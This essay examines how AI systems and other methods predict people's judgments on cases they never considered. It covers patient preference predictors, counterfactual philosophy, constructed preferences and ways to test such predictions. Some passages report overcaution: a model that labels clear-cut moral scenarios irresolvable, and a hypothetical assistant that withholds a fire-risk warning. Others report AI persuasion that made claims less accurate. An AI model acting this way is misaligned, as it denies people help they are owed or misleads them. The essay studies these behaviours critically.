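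*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes creating a digital twin for medical decisions by further training a language model on material about the individual patient, such as emails, health records, social media posts, questionnaires and interviews. The model could predict the patient's choice and point to evidence for it, such as an old email in which he wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if a stroke left him unable to communicate. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues report that they are still working on a prototype.

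### Tests on people and on synthetic patients

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built three models, none of them a language model, to predict whether people would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants who had answered that question in a European survey on health, ageing and retirement. One model used only demographics, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added personal values and attitudes. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest.

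Two studies tested GPT-4 on synthetic patients generated from real patients' choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed the model 28 of each patient's choices between cancer treatments and had it predict 20 more. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team had GPT-4 predict a patient's choice between two donor kidneys from up to five of that patient's earlier choices.

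In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in Singapore train an assistant based on GPT-4o to speak for them. Participants watched a short video, read about CPR, and told the assistant what they valued and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then decided whether they would want CPR in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a terminal illness with weeks to live. After each decision, they saw the assistant's recommendation and its reasons, said whether they agreed, and gave feedback for the next round.

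| Test | Choices predicted | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | One CPR question, 1,811 people | Up to 70.6% | Partners: about 58% |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 20 choices each, 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% | Guessing: 50% |
| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | One choice each, 605 synthetic patients | 80.0% | Guessing: 50% |
| Sim and colleagues | Five CPR decisions each, 15 people | 74.7% | Most common answer in each scenario: 70.7% |

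The Swiss study is the only one of these that compared a model with people who knew the person. All three of its models beat the partners. The partners' figure of 58 percent comes from a podcast episode about the study, Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, which says that there were about 800 partners and that a fair number answered "I don't know." If the researchers counted those answers as mistakes, 58 percent understates how often partners were right when they guessed. As with digital twins, the models also have to be compared with always predicting the most common answer. According to the podcast, demographic facts such as age and sex predicted answers better than people's values or medical history did, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to gain much from personal data.

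Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy on cancer treatments as comparable to that of surrogates, but GPT-4 was given 28 of the patient's choices on similar questions, which surrogates don't normally have. When given only five earlier choices, it was right 80 percent of the time about kidneys but only 53 percent about cancer treatments. Synthetic patients are also easier to predict than real ones in one respect, because the same statistical formula generates all their answers, whereas a real patient can think of a new consideration partway through.

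Sim and colleagues report 86.7 percent agreement, which is higher than the figure in the table. Their figure counts people as agreeing if they accepted the recommendation after reading it, including nine cases in which they had just chosen the opposite. Before they saw the recommendation, their choices matched it in 56 of 75 cases, or 74.7 percent. Giving everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched their choices in 53 cases. In the nine cases where people switched, the assistant may have persuaded them or given them a reason they accepted on reflection. They may also have defended the answer in front of them, as the experiments on choice blindness suggest people sometimes do.

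### When preferences change

A prediction about treatment may have to remain correct for years. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same over time and after changes in health. But about 30 percent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. People can also change their preferences within a single session. Nine of Sim's 15 participants changed at least one stated preference between scenarios, mostly their goals for care or how much pain and cost they would accept. The activities they valued in daily life changed little.

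Such changes could greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Suppose 30 percent of people reverse a yes-or-no answer between a survey and the time the decision is made. A model that matched every survey answer would correctly predict 70 percent of the later ones. A model that matched 70.6 percent of the survey answers would correctly predict only about 58 percent of the later ones, if its mistakes were unrelated to who changed their mind.

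A change in health also makes it less clear which judgment to predict. A healthy woman might say she would refuse treatment if paralyzed, then find after an accident that she wants to live. If she later loses consciousness, her earlier statement is a poor guide to what she last wanted. Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences a patient held when last able to decide, so their model would need information from after the accident. A model trained on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions learns what they expect to want, which may differ from what they would want once ill.

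### Answers about an imagined illness

All these accuracy figures come from people who could still answer, or from synthetic patients modeled on them. Doctors would use the predictions for patients who cannot answer, and Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to find out what treatment such patients want at the time. They suspect that even 68 percent may overstate surrogates' accuracy in real cases, where surrogates have to absorb complicated medical facts while stressed and grieving.

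A short scenario also leaves out much of what happens in a hospital. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticizes predictors for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, using intensive care for severe brain injuries as its example. Survey answers may also fall short of considered judgments. Someone who overestimates how often CPR succeeds may say yes to it on a questionnaire and no after a doctor explains the odds, but a model tested against the questionnaire would be scored as accurate for predicting yes.

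Earp and colleagues propose supplementing hypothetical scenarios with studies of people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would predict these patients' wishes from earlier data, then compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering. This would be a better test, but illness may have changed the patients who recover, so they may not give the answers they would have given before. The comparison after recovery would also leave out everyone who died, including patients whose doctors withheld treatment because they predicted the patient would refuse it.

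Earp and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain, but they argue that it also affects relatives' predictions and that the available methods should be compared on the same cases. That works if every method loses about the same accuracy when illness is real rather than imagined, which nobody has shown. A daughter who has watched her mother go through a month of treatment may know things that are missing from the data of a model trained earlier. But she is also exhausted and frightened, which could impair her judgment without affecting the model. The comparison could therefore give different results at the bedside than in a survey. The same problem arises outside medicine when accuracy figures are extended to cases that no one can check.

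Hospital records contain real decisions about real illnesses rather than answers to hypothetical questions, but they may not record what the patient wanted. In a post on a BMJ blog, the developers of a resuscitation tool describe how hard it was to choose what to predict. They could have trained it on the instruction in the patient's file, the instruction she would have wanted, the one she and her doctor would have agreed on, or whether staff would actually attempt CPR. Only the instruction she would have wanted matters for substituted judgment.

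### Doubtful data and missing reasons

Records can also carry the effects of past injustice into a prediction. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, and attributes this to historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A model trained on these orders could mistake distrust of doctors for a wish to be resuscitated. According to the paper, models based on an individual patient's data should do much better. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of predictors, but concerns about bias against minorities and the denial of expensive care were a major theme.

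Personal data can mislead too, because people often use social media to show the life they want others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that a model could use interviews, questionnaires and health records instead, and that people should decide in advance which data it may use. They add that people present themselves favorably in formal care planning as well, for example by playing up family or religious values. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks existing methods are more authentic, but it also means better data may be hard to find.

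Another objection, which would apply even to a very accurate predictor, is that decisions about a patient should reflect her own values, not the preferences of people of the same age, race or income. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes this as a key limitation of predictors based on demographics. The personalized model was meant to meet this objection. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that the model still fails to respect autonomy, because it cannot grasp the patient's own reasons as someone who shares her life can. A year later, Starke helped build the Swiss predictor.

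Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment if he were in a coma with little chance of recovery, even if nobody knows why. They also doubt that relatives usually know the patient's reasons, since relatives often mispredict the patient's choice. And a model could cite documents for the family to assess, although a language model might find a suitable quotation for whichever answer it gave. The email about the stroke would still be evidence, but the family should read it themselves and ask what else the patient had written.

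Starke and Jox also worry that a personalized language model would default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem to settle by experiment. Peng's experiments with digital twins suggest that the problem is serious, since personal data barely improved predictions on new studies.

How accurate a predictor must be depends on what would happen without it. In 2024, Earp and colleagues argued that it need only be somewhat more accurate than relatives. Critics reply that its advantage should be larger because of the costs and risks, particularly if doctors use it to question a relative's judgment. The standard could be lower for patients who have nobody to speak for them, since the alternative may be a decision made without any information about their wishes. Six of Sim's 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust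 to speak for them.

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest using the model earlier, to draft a person's advance directive (the document recording which treatments she would want) while she can still correct it. This avoids some of these difficulties, because her approval would be real rather than hypothetical, at least for the situations the draft covers. It would still be safer for her to answer the directive's questions before seeing the model's draft.

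## Whether there is a fact about what someone would have judged

Doctors who predict an unconscious patient's wishes can be right only if there is a fact about what the patient would want. In most of the cases so far, the worry was that nobody could check the prediction, but in some cases there may be no such fact.

### Three kinds of missing answer

People say a case has "no ground truth" in at least three situations. The shop owner's instruction to reply only in formal English can illustrate all of them.

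Suppose a French customer wrote to the shop last year. The owner thought it over and decided that such customers should get a reply in both languages, but she never added this to the instruction. An answer exists even though nobody recorded it, and someone could get it by asking her.

Now suppose she made the same decision, told no one, and died. An assistant that guesses "both languages" is still right, but nobody will ever find out. A patient who had made up her mind about ventilators before she lost consciousness may be in this position.

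Finally, suppose she never thought about customers who write in French. She would insist on English if she thought first of the shop's image, but would want both languages if she thought first of the sale she might lose. If nothing about her makes one starting point better than the other, no single answer exists. An experimenter who asked her would still get an answer and could score a prediction against it, but the score would depend on what she happened to think of first that day.

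Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* quotes two stories from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In the first, two brothers toss a coin, and someone runs off with it before they see how it landed. One brother is sure it was heads and the other is sure it was tails. One of them is right, though they will never know which. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the brothers argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker saw little reason to say that either brother must be right in this case, unless some further fact settles it. A judgment that nobody has made is like the untossed coin, so the question is whether anything about the person settles how she would have judged.

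### What people are disposed to judge

People may have dispositions to judge cases they have never considered, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. The sugar's structure determines what water would do to it, and something about a person may likewise determine how they would judge a new case. For example, a business owner has not considered every insult an AI assistant could send to a customer, but she would surely object to each of them.

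*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) builds a theory of value on such dispositions. Roughly, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something, Lewis meant wanting to want it, and his ideal conditions required imagining it as fully as possible. The theory reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, but people's current opinions about value can still be wrong. The owner could be mistaken about what she values if she has never imagined getting a reply she could not read.

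Lewis was defining value for "us", not predicting one person's verdict on one case. In the same symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith comes closer by applying this kind of theory to the rightness of actions. One can adapt the idea further and say that a person would endorse an action if she is now disposed to approve of it under good conditions for reflection. What she would endorse is then a fact about her, even if she has never considered the action.

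The experiment on kidney patients gives this view some support. In cases where nearly everyone agreed, people almost never changed their answers over two weeks, which suggests that something lasting in them produced those answers. But a disposition need not favor one outcome so strongly. A loaded die may be disposed to land on six 60 percent of the time, and a person may be disposed to approve of something 60 percent of the time. Her dispositions would then determine how likely she is to approve, but not whether she would.

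A test can also change the disposition it is supposed to reveal. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if it would disappear when put to the test. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis imagines a sorcerer who would make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anything struck it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* reports a wide consensus that counterexamples have refuted the simple view of dispositions, on which being fragile, for example, just means that a thing would break if struck.

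Something similar could happen to the owner. She may lean toward English until someone asks whether a customer should get a reply he can't read, and the question may change her mind. A model that predicted her initial inclination would then get her later answer wrong. Her later answer matters more for considered judgment, so a predictor needs information about both her current views and how she tends to revise them.

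### Would she or wouldn't she?

Stalnaker also defended a general principle, called conditional excluded middle, that seems to guarantee an answer. For any supposition A and outcome C, one of two statements is true: if A had happened, C would have happened, or if A had happened, C would not have happened. In symbols, with ">" for "if it had been that ..., it would have been that ...":

(A > C) or (A > not C)

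The principle implies that one of two statements about the owner is true: if she had considered the bilingual reply, she would have approved of it, or if she had considered it, she would not have approved of it. This is a stronger claim than the truism that, if she had considered the reply, she would have either approved of it or not, which can hold even if neither statement is true.

In Stalnaker's original account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible world most like ours in which A happens. He assumed that there is always exactly one such world, and that C either happens in it or does not. Lewis rejected the assumption that there is always exactly one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* gives his example, which he borrowed from W. V. Quine. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might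 both have been Italian or, equally well, both French, so no single world is most like ours.

The best evidence for the principle comes from how people talk. Someone who asks whether the owner would have approved and hears "no" will usually conclude that she would have disapproved. *Talking about worlds* points out that it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been, as even Lewis conceded. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz reexamine this sort of evidence in *Illusions of Commutativity*. The evidence may reflect a habit of speech, as when "I don't think it will rain" conveys that the speaker expects dry weather, although the sentence is also literally true if the speaker has no opinion.

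Even if the principle is correct, there may be no answer to predict. Hájek explains in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that, on Stalnaker's revised 1981 account, when several worlds are equally close, one picks among them arbitrarily, and a statement is true only if it is true on every pick. If the owner approves in some of the closest worlds and disapproves in others, "either she would have approved or she would not have" is true on every pick, as the principle requires. But neither half is true on every pick, so the question of what she would have judged has no answer.

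Others accept that, even in such cases, either the person would have made the judgment or they would not have. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* defends this principle and argues that, if it holds, facts about what would have happened aren't settled by how things actually are. On this view, two owners could have identical brains, memories and surroundings and still differ in what they would have decided. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, similarly proposes basic, unobservable facts that make "would" statements true. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism* and traces the idea to the Molinists, theologians who held that God knows what each person would freely choose in any circumstances.

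An assistant doesn't need to resolve this dispute. If the extra facts exist, no amount of information about the owner would reveal them, so they can't make her judgments more predictable. They also don't support the claim that her present dispositions determine her verdict, since they are meant to settle what her dispositions leave open.

### When she might have said no

Hájek thinks both brothers in the second coin story are wrong. If the toss is a matter of chance, the coin might have landed tails, so "it would have landed heads" is false. By the same reasoning, "she would approve" is false whenever she might not approve.

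A very high chance that someone would approve is not enough to make it true that she would. Hájek shows this with 100 million tosses of a heavily biased coin, but a smaller example also works. Suppose an assistant has drafted 1,000 replies to unforeseen messages, and the owner has an independent 99 percent chance of approving each one if she considers them all. If a 99 percent chance were enough to make "she would approve" true, it would be true of every reply, so she would approve all 1,000. But the chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so by the same standard it is also true that she would fail to approve at least one. Any standard short of certainty leads to the same contradiction if there are enough replies.

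Hájek argues that even if everything, including the owner's brain, follows strict laws with no element of chance, the supposition "if she had considered the message" is too vague for those laws to determine her judgment. It does not specify when she considered it, what mood she was in, or what she had just been reading. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington makes the same point about coins. The laws determine how a coin would land only if one specifies the toss down to the smallest detail. Such details affect moral judgments too, since even philosophers judge a case differently depending on which case they saw before it.

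The argument is hard to fault if one accepts that "would" and "might not" exclude each other, but it also makes many ordinary claims false. Hájek accepts that even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, because quantum physics allows a minute chance that he would not. He thinks people who say such things are harmlessly rounding very high chances up to certainty. An assistant therefore has no reason to hesitate just because he counts "she would object to an insult" as false. The assistant needs to distinguish that case from one in which her approval is a toss-up, and Hájek's argument makes the "would" claim false in both. His proposed replacement, stating the chance of an outcome given a supposition, does distinguish them.

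### Preferences built while answering

Psychologists have a different reason to doubt that people have an answer before they are asked. In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often form their preferences while answering a question, instead of recalling them.

Some of his evidence came from experiments he had published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like the following:

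| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Lose otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

Many people chose to play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 73 percent of participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. They proposed that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, while choosing draws it to the odds.

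It is hard to say which bet these people really preferred. Slovic repeated a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If the third umpire is right about preferences, the owner has no preference about French customers until someone asks. Asking whether she objects to French could then produce a different preference from asking how much she would pay to provide it.

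But an answer can be definite even if a person has to construct it. Few people have memorized 17 × 24, yet everyone who works it out correctly gets 408. Preferences would be just as definite if every sensible way of constructing them led to the same result. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets were nearly equal in value, so which one people preferred could depend on whether they were choosing between the bets or pricing them. If one bet had paid ten times as much on average, people would presumably have both chosen it and priced it higher. These experiments are therefore evidence against a definite answer mainly when the options are close in value.

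Preference reversals between bets also show that accurate prediction does not prove there was an answer beforehand. People reversed their preferences in a consistent direction, so a model told whether they were choosing or pricing could predict many of their responses, even if they had no preference between the bets independent of how they were asked.

### Hart's toy car

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a related doubt about instructions in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The people who made the rule wanted a quiet park and had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind. They never considered whether to give up some of that quiet so that children could enjoy electric toy cars. When a child arrives with one, they have to choose. Hart claims that in choosing, they make their original aim more definite rather than uncover a decision it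 already contained.

The French message fits this description well. The owner wanted her shop to sound formal but had not weighed that against being understood. If Hart is right, her instruction does not yet contain an answer for an assistant to find.

Hart thought that some cases nobody foresaw were already settled. A model of bus that came out after the rule was made is plainly a vehicle, and slang that became popular after the owner wrote her instruction is plainly casual language. Someone's other commitments can also settle a conflict she never considered. If the owner has always put sales ahead of style, in her advertising and her shop window as well as her letters, she may have little left to choose. Hart could reply that extending this pattern to a new case is itself a choice. That may be so, but someone with her priorities would be very unlikely to choose differently.

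Her choice could thus be predictable even if she has not made it. This limits how far Hart's argument counts against prediction, but it does not show that someone else may make the choice for her. A person could predict a friend's vote perfectly and still have no right to cast it. An assistant that acts on its forecast of the owner's choice makes her aim more definite on her behalf, and it should let her know so that she can choose differently next time.

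### When every way of reflecting agrees

The arguments on both sides leave room for an intermediate view, on which a person has a determinate verdict if and only if every acceptable way of reflecting would lead her to the same one. This view has the same structure as Stalnaker's revised account, with ways of reflecting in place of possible worlds.

Because of Hájek's point about chance, "lead to" has to mean something weaker than certainty. Let p(r) be the probability that the owner approves after reflecting in way r, and let ε be a small probability of error that one is willing to ignore, such as 1 percent.

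- She determinately approves if p(r) ≥ 1 − ε for every acceptable r.
- She determinately disapproves if p(r) ≤ ε for every acceptable r.
- Otherwise, she has no determinate verdict.

Suppose there are three acceptable ways for her to reflect. She can start from the image of her shop, start from the customer's needs, or talk it over with her staff. The table gives made-up probabilities that she would approve of four replies to French customers, all under the same instruction.

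| Proposed reply | Starting from the shop's image | Starting from the customer | Talking with staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning in both languages that a heater she sold is a fire risk | 99% | 99% | 99% | Approves |
| A joke in French slang | 1% | 1% | 1% | Disapproves |
| An answer in both languages about delivery times | 20% | 85% | 60% | No determinate verdict |
| A bilingual letter with the French text first | 50% | 50% | 50% | No determinate verdict |

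Sending the warning goes against the literal wording of her instruction, and she may never have imagined the situation, but it is still clear enough what she would want. An assistant that refused to send the warning because she had not addressed the case would be wrong about what she would want. This doesn't mean she would approve of every reply in a long list of such cases, as the example with 1,000 drafts showed.

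This position also explains why the other arguments seem convincing. People who think there is always a fact tend to be thinking of cases like the fire warning. Slovic's bets and Hart's toy car are more like the question about delivery times, where the answer depends on what a person attends to first.

### Predicting a probability instead

The last two rows of the table both lack a verdict, but they differ in what a model could predict. For the order of the languages, the owner has a 50 percent chance of approving no matter how she reflects. A model could predict that probability correctly or incorrectly, even though there is no verdict to predict.

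For the question about delivery times, the probability depends on how she reflects. To get a single number, one has to decide how much weight to give each way. Equal weights give an average of 55 percent. If she would start from the shop's image 80 percent of the time and reflect in each of the other ways 10 percent of the time, the average is 30.5 percent. The second figure could be a good forecast of how she would react if asked, but it partly depends on which thought tends to come to her first, and she might not want that to decide the matter.

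Reporting the range, from 20 to 85 percent, would be more accurate. Hájek makes a similar suggestion about chances in general. He doubts that vague suppositions support exact figures, and considers a statement such as "with chance at least 0.97" safer than one that gives eight decimal places.

A reported probability also doesn't show whether the person has already decided. A model might give 60 percent either because the owner made up her mind last year and the model doesn't know which way, or because she could still go either way. More information about her would move the first estimate toward 0 or 100 percent but wouldn't change the second. In the first case, the assistant should try to find out what she decided. In the second, asking her is still worthwhile because it gives her the chance to decide.

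### Who decides how to reflect

Everything in the table depends on which ways of reflecting count as acceptable, because the owner has a determinate verdict only if they all lead to the same one. If only one way is acceptable, the owner has a verdict whenever that way reliably leads to one. Accepting another way can remove a determinate verdict but never create one. Anyone who wants a particular answer could therefore get it by excluding the ways of reflecting that lead to other answers.

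Requiring only that the person have all the relevant facts does not avoid the choice. It corrects plain mistakes, such as the owner's belief that all her French customers read English well. But once she knows everything about her customers, she still has to weigh formality against being understood, and no further fact about them would settle how. The order in which she learned the facts might also affect her conclusion. And a being that knew everything would think so differently from her that she might see no reason to defer to it.

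Another option is to settle this by her own present standards, since the judgment is supposed to be hers. However, she may be torn about how to reflect, just as she is about the French reply. She may also have bad standards, such as a policy of never reading complaints. If her present standards are beyond criticism, she can't be wrong to avoid information that would have changed her mind.

Appealing to the standards a person would have after reflecting well is circular, because one first has to know what reflecting well involves. A way of reflecting also doesn't count as good just because it leads her to approve of it afterwards. Converts to a sect often believe that their conversion opened their eyes, and they would believe this whether or not the sect had manipulated them.

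Some ways of reaching a judgment are easy to rule out. If flattery or relentless pressure could bring the owner to any conclusion, the one she reaches that way is no evidence of what she values. But this test can rule out too much, because people also grow attached to whichever town they were raised in, and few would call that manipulation. A safer approach is to take small steps that she already accepts, such as sleeping on the question, reading the customer's message in translation and hearing from someone who speaks French. Each step may put her in a better position to choose the next. Eventually, though, she will reach a step that reasonable people disagree about, and she will have to decide whether to take it.

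Whoever builds or instructs the assistant often makes this choice without noticing. Anthropic directs the model to consider what a business would most plausibly want, but doesn't specify how long the owner has thought about it, or with whom, so the model has to assume those details. It would be better for the owner to say what kinds of reflection she trusts, ideally before she knows which answer each would favor. She should be free to revise the list when she sees what answers it leads to, as Rawls allowed people to revise their principles. If she considers the French message herself and says no, but the assistant predicts that every acceptable way of reflecting leads to yes, the assistant has a reason to ask her to think again, but not to overrule her.

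## What can be measured when no one has judged the case

If nobody has asked a person about a case, researchers have no answer to compare with a model's prediction of her judgment. They can still test the model on other cases, wait for new cases, ask a panel to judge the case, ask her whether she agrees with the prediction, or check whether several models predict the same thing. Each test depends on an assumption that may be false.

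### Hidden cases and new ones

The most common test is to hide people's verdicts from the model and count how often it predicts them correctly. The result applies to a case nobody has judged only if the verdicts were really hidden and the test cases resemble that case.

A test case may not be new to a model, either because it appeared in the training data or because it resembles cases that did. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that 66 of the 69 papers it surveyed used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. For this reason, half of the 1,000 scenarios in *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, are due to be kept private. But a private case can still be similar to cases the model has seen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Julia Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of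 telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Test cases are also limited to situations their writers thought of, and an assistant may have to handle one that nobody anticipated.

Waiting for new cases protects better against leaks. Researchers note when the model's training ended, collect cases that arise afterwards, and have people judge them. The owner could do this herself by judging some of next month's messages before she reads the assistant's replies. But most of those messages will resemble last month's, so they won't test the assistant on unfamiliar cases. Collecting enough unusual ones may take so long that the developer replaces the model first. Researchers also have to make sure that the answers weren't already available to the model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on 568 forecasting questions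 and found 414 with no signs of leaked outcomes.

### Cases nobody can ask about

Both of these tests measure accuracy only where someone can give an answer. They can't measure it when the person is unconscious or dead, or when asking would defeat the purpose, as when an assistant is helping to plan a surprise party for that person.

Suppose people can check 80 percent of a model's predictions, and 10 percent of those turn out to be wrong. Let c be the share of cases that people can check, e the error rate among them, and u the unknown error rate among the rest. Then

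overall error = c × e + (1 − c) × u

In this example, the overall error is 0.08 + 0.2u. Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall error is between 8 and 28 percent. Anyone who reports it as 10 percent is assuming the model does equally well on the cases nobody checked.

| Share of cases people can check | Error on those cases | Lowest possible overall error | Highest possible overall error |
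|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| 80% | 5% | 4% | 24% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 14.5% |

The difference between the last two columns always equals the share of cases nobody can check. A more accurate model lowers both figures but not the difference between them.

A model is unlikely to be wrong about every unchecked case, but it may well do worse on unchecked cases than on checked ones. Park and colleagues' digital twins became less accurate when the researchers withheld closely related questions, and the cases nobody can ask about may be even less related to anything the person has said. If the error rate on unchecked cases were three times the rate on checked ones, the overall error rate would be 14 percent.

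Many other cases are unchecked only because nobody has had time to ask, and a random sample can be used to estimate the assistant's error rate on those. If the owner judges 200 messages drawn at random from thousands she never read, and the assistant was wrong about 20, its error rate on all of them is probably within about four percentage points of 10 percent. This doesn't work if the assistant chooses which messages to show her, because it might pick the ones it found difficult, and its error rate on those would be a poor guide to the rest.

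### Two panels, two procedures

When a person can't judge a case herself, a panel can judge it instead. Researchers recruit people like her, give them time, information and opposing arguments, and compare their verdict with the model's prediction. The cases can be newly invented. The test assumes that the panel's verdict can stand in for hers. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a public would think, as in deliberative polls. But a panel of shop owners can only show what shop owners tend to want, and a particular owner may be unusual.

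The test also assumes that another sound procedure would have produced the same verdict, which researchers can check by running several panels. Suppose four panels each answer yes or no on the same 100 new cases. Panels A and B hear experts and discuss each case in small groups. Panels C and D study the same material alone, write down the best arguments on each side, and vote. A and B agree on 92 cases, as do C and D, but any two panels with different procedures agree on only 80.

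Panels that used the same procedure still disagreed on eight of the 100 cases, because of chance factors such as who was on the panel and who spoke first. Panels that used different procedures disagreed on 20, so about 12 of those disagreements are due to the procedure. This estimate is slightly low, because chance sometimes makes two panels agree even though their procedures favor different verdicts. If chance affects every case equally, the procedures favor different verdicts on about 14 cases. With so few cases, either estimate could be off by several.

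If the researchers had run only panels A and B, they would not have found that panel C disagrees with panel A on 20 of the 100 cases. A model that matched panel A on every case would disagree with panel C on the same 20.

The rule for combining the members' votes can also matter. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different ways of aggregating people's moral judgments give different results, and that there is no way to choose among them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) could compare such methods because its questions were factual, whereas moral questions have no answer key to show which rule is best. Weighted voting gave groups of people the highest accuracy, 65.3 percent, up from 45.8 percent before they had read any arguments.

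### Verdicts where procedures agree, warnings where they don't

If sound ways of reflecting lead to different verdicts on a case, there may be no single verdict to predict. Scoring a model against a panel that used one of these procedures rewards the model for guessing which procedure the researchers chose. It would be fairer to score its verdicts on cases where the procedures agree, and to score whether it flags the other cases as uncertain. Because any two panels may disagree by chance, researchers would need several panels for each procedure to tell which cases the procedures disagree on.

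Suppose the procedures agree on 80 cases and disagree on 20. The table compares three invented models. In the last column, a warning counts as a miss, and a verdict on a disputed case has an even chance of matching panel A's.

| Model | Correct verdicts on the 80 agreed cases | Needless warnings on those cases | Warnings on the 20 disputed cases | Matches with panel A, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
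| Always gives a verdict | 76 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Warns selectively | 74 | 4 | 16 | 76 |
| Always warns | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The first model scores ten points higher than the second against panel A alone, although it never identifies a disputed case. An assistant built on the first model would have no way to tell when to check with the owner, while one built on the third would check with her about everything.

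Needless warnings must count against a model, because models do give them. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to make a small Google model's moral verdicts steadier by showing it four worked examples. The model then called 32 of 587 fairly clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. On the Reddit dilemmas of Russo and colleagues, models made the opposite mistake and overlooked much of the disagreement.

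### Asking whether people endorse the prediction

Researchers can also show the person the predicted verdict, usually with the model's reasons, and ask whether she endorses it. This is easy to do and lets the person whose judgment counts decide. It assumes that she would reject a wrong prediction, but choice blindness or persuasion could lead her to endorse one.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) analyzed the answers of 1,269 people who read advice about whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Of those who read advice from ChatGPT in favor of sacrificing one person to save five, 70 percent thought it right to push him, compared with 27 percent of those who read advice against it. If the advice had instead been a prediction of each reader's judgment, and had influenced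 readers as much, 70 percent would have agreed with a prediction of "push" and 73 percent with a prediction of "don't push." Readers would therefore have agreed with about 72 percent of predictions chosen by coin toss, even though such predictions use no information about the readers.

The arguments made no clear difference. When the researchers removed them and left only ChatGPT's advice, the shares in favor of pushing were 77 and 23 percent. So a person who agrees with a well-argued prediction may not be responding to the argument. However, participants gave no verdict before they saw the advice, and many may not have had a firm view.

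AI systems can also win over people who start out opposed. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy proposals with either an AI system or a human trying to persuade them. Of those who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with various groups of human persuaders, including elite debaters.

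These systems had instructions to persuade, which an assistant making predictions would not normally have. But training an assistant to make predictions that people endorse could accidentally produce a similar result, because it would favor whatever explanations people accept. Those explanations might also be less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that where training and prompting made models more persuasive, they also made their claims less accurate.

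### Offering a rival verdict

A better version of the test gives the person two verdicts, each with an equally good argument, and does not reveal which one the model predicted. Each argument helps her find weaknesses in the other, and wanting to agree with the assistant no longer pushes her toward either verdict.

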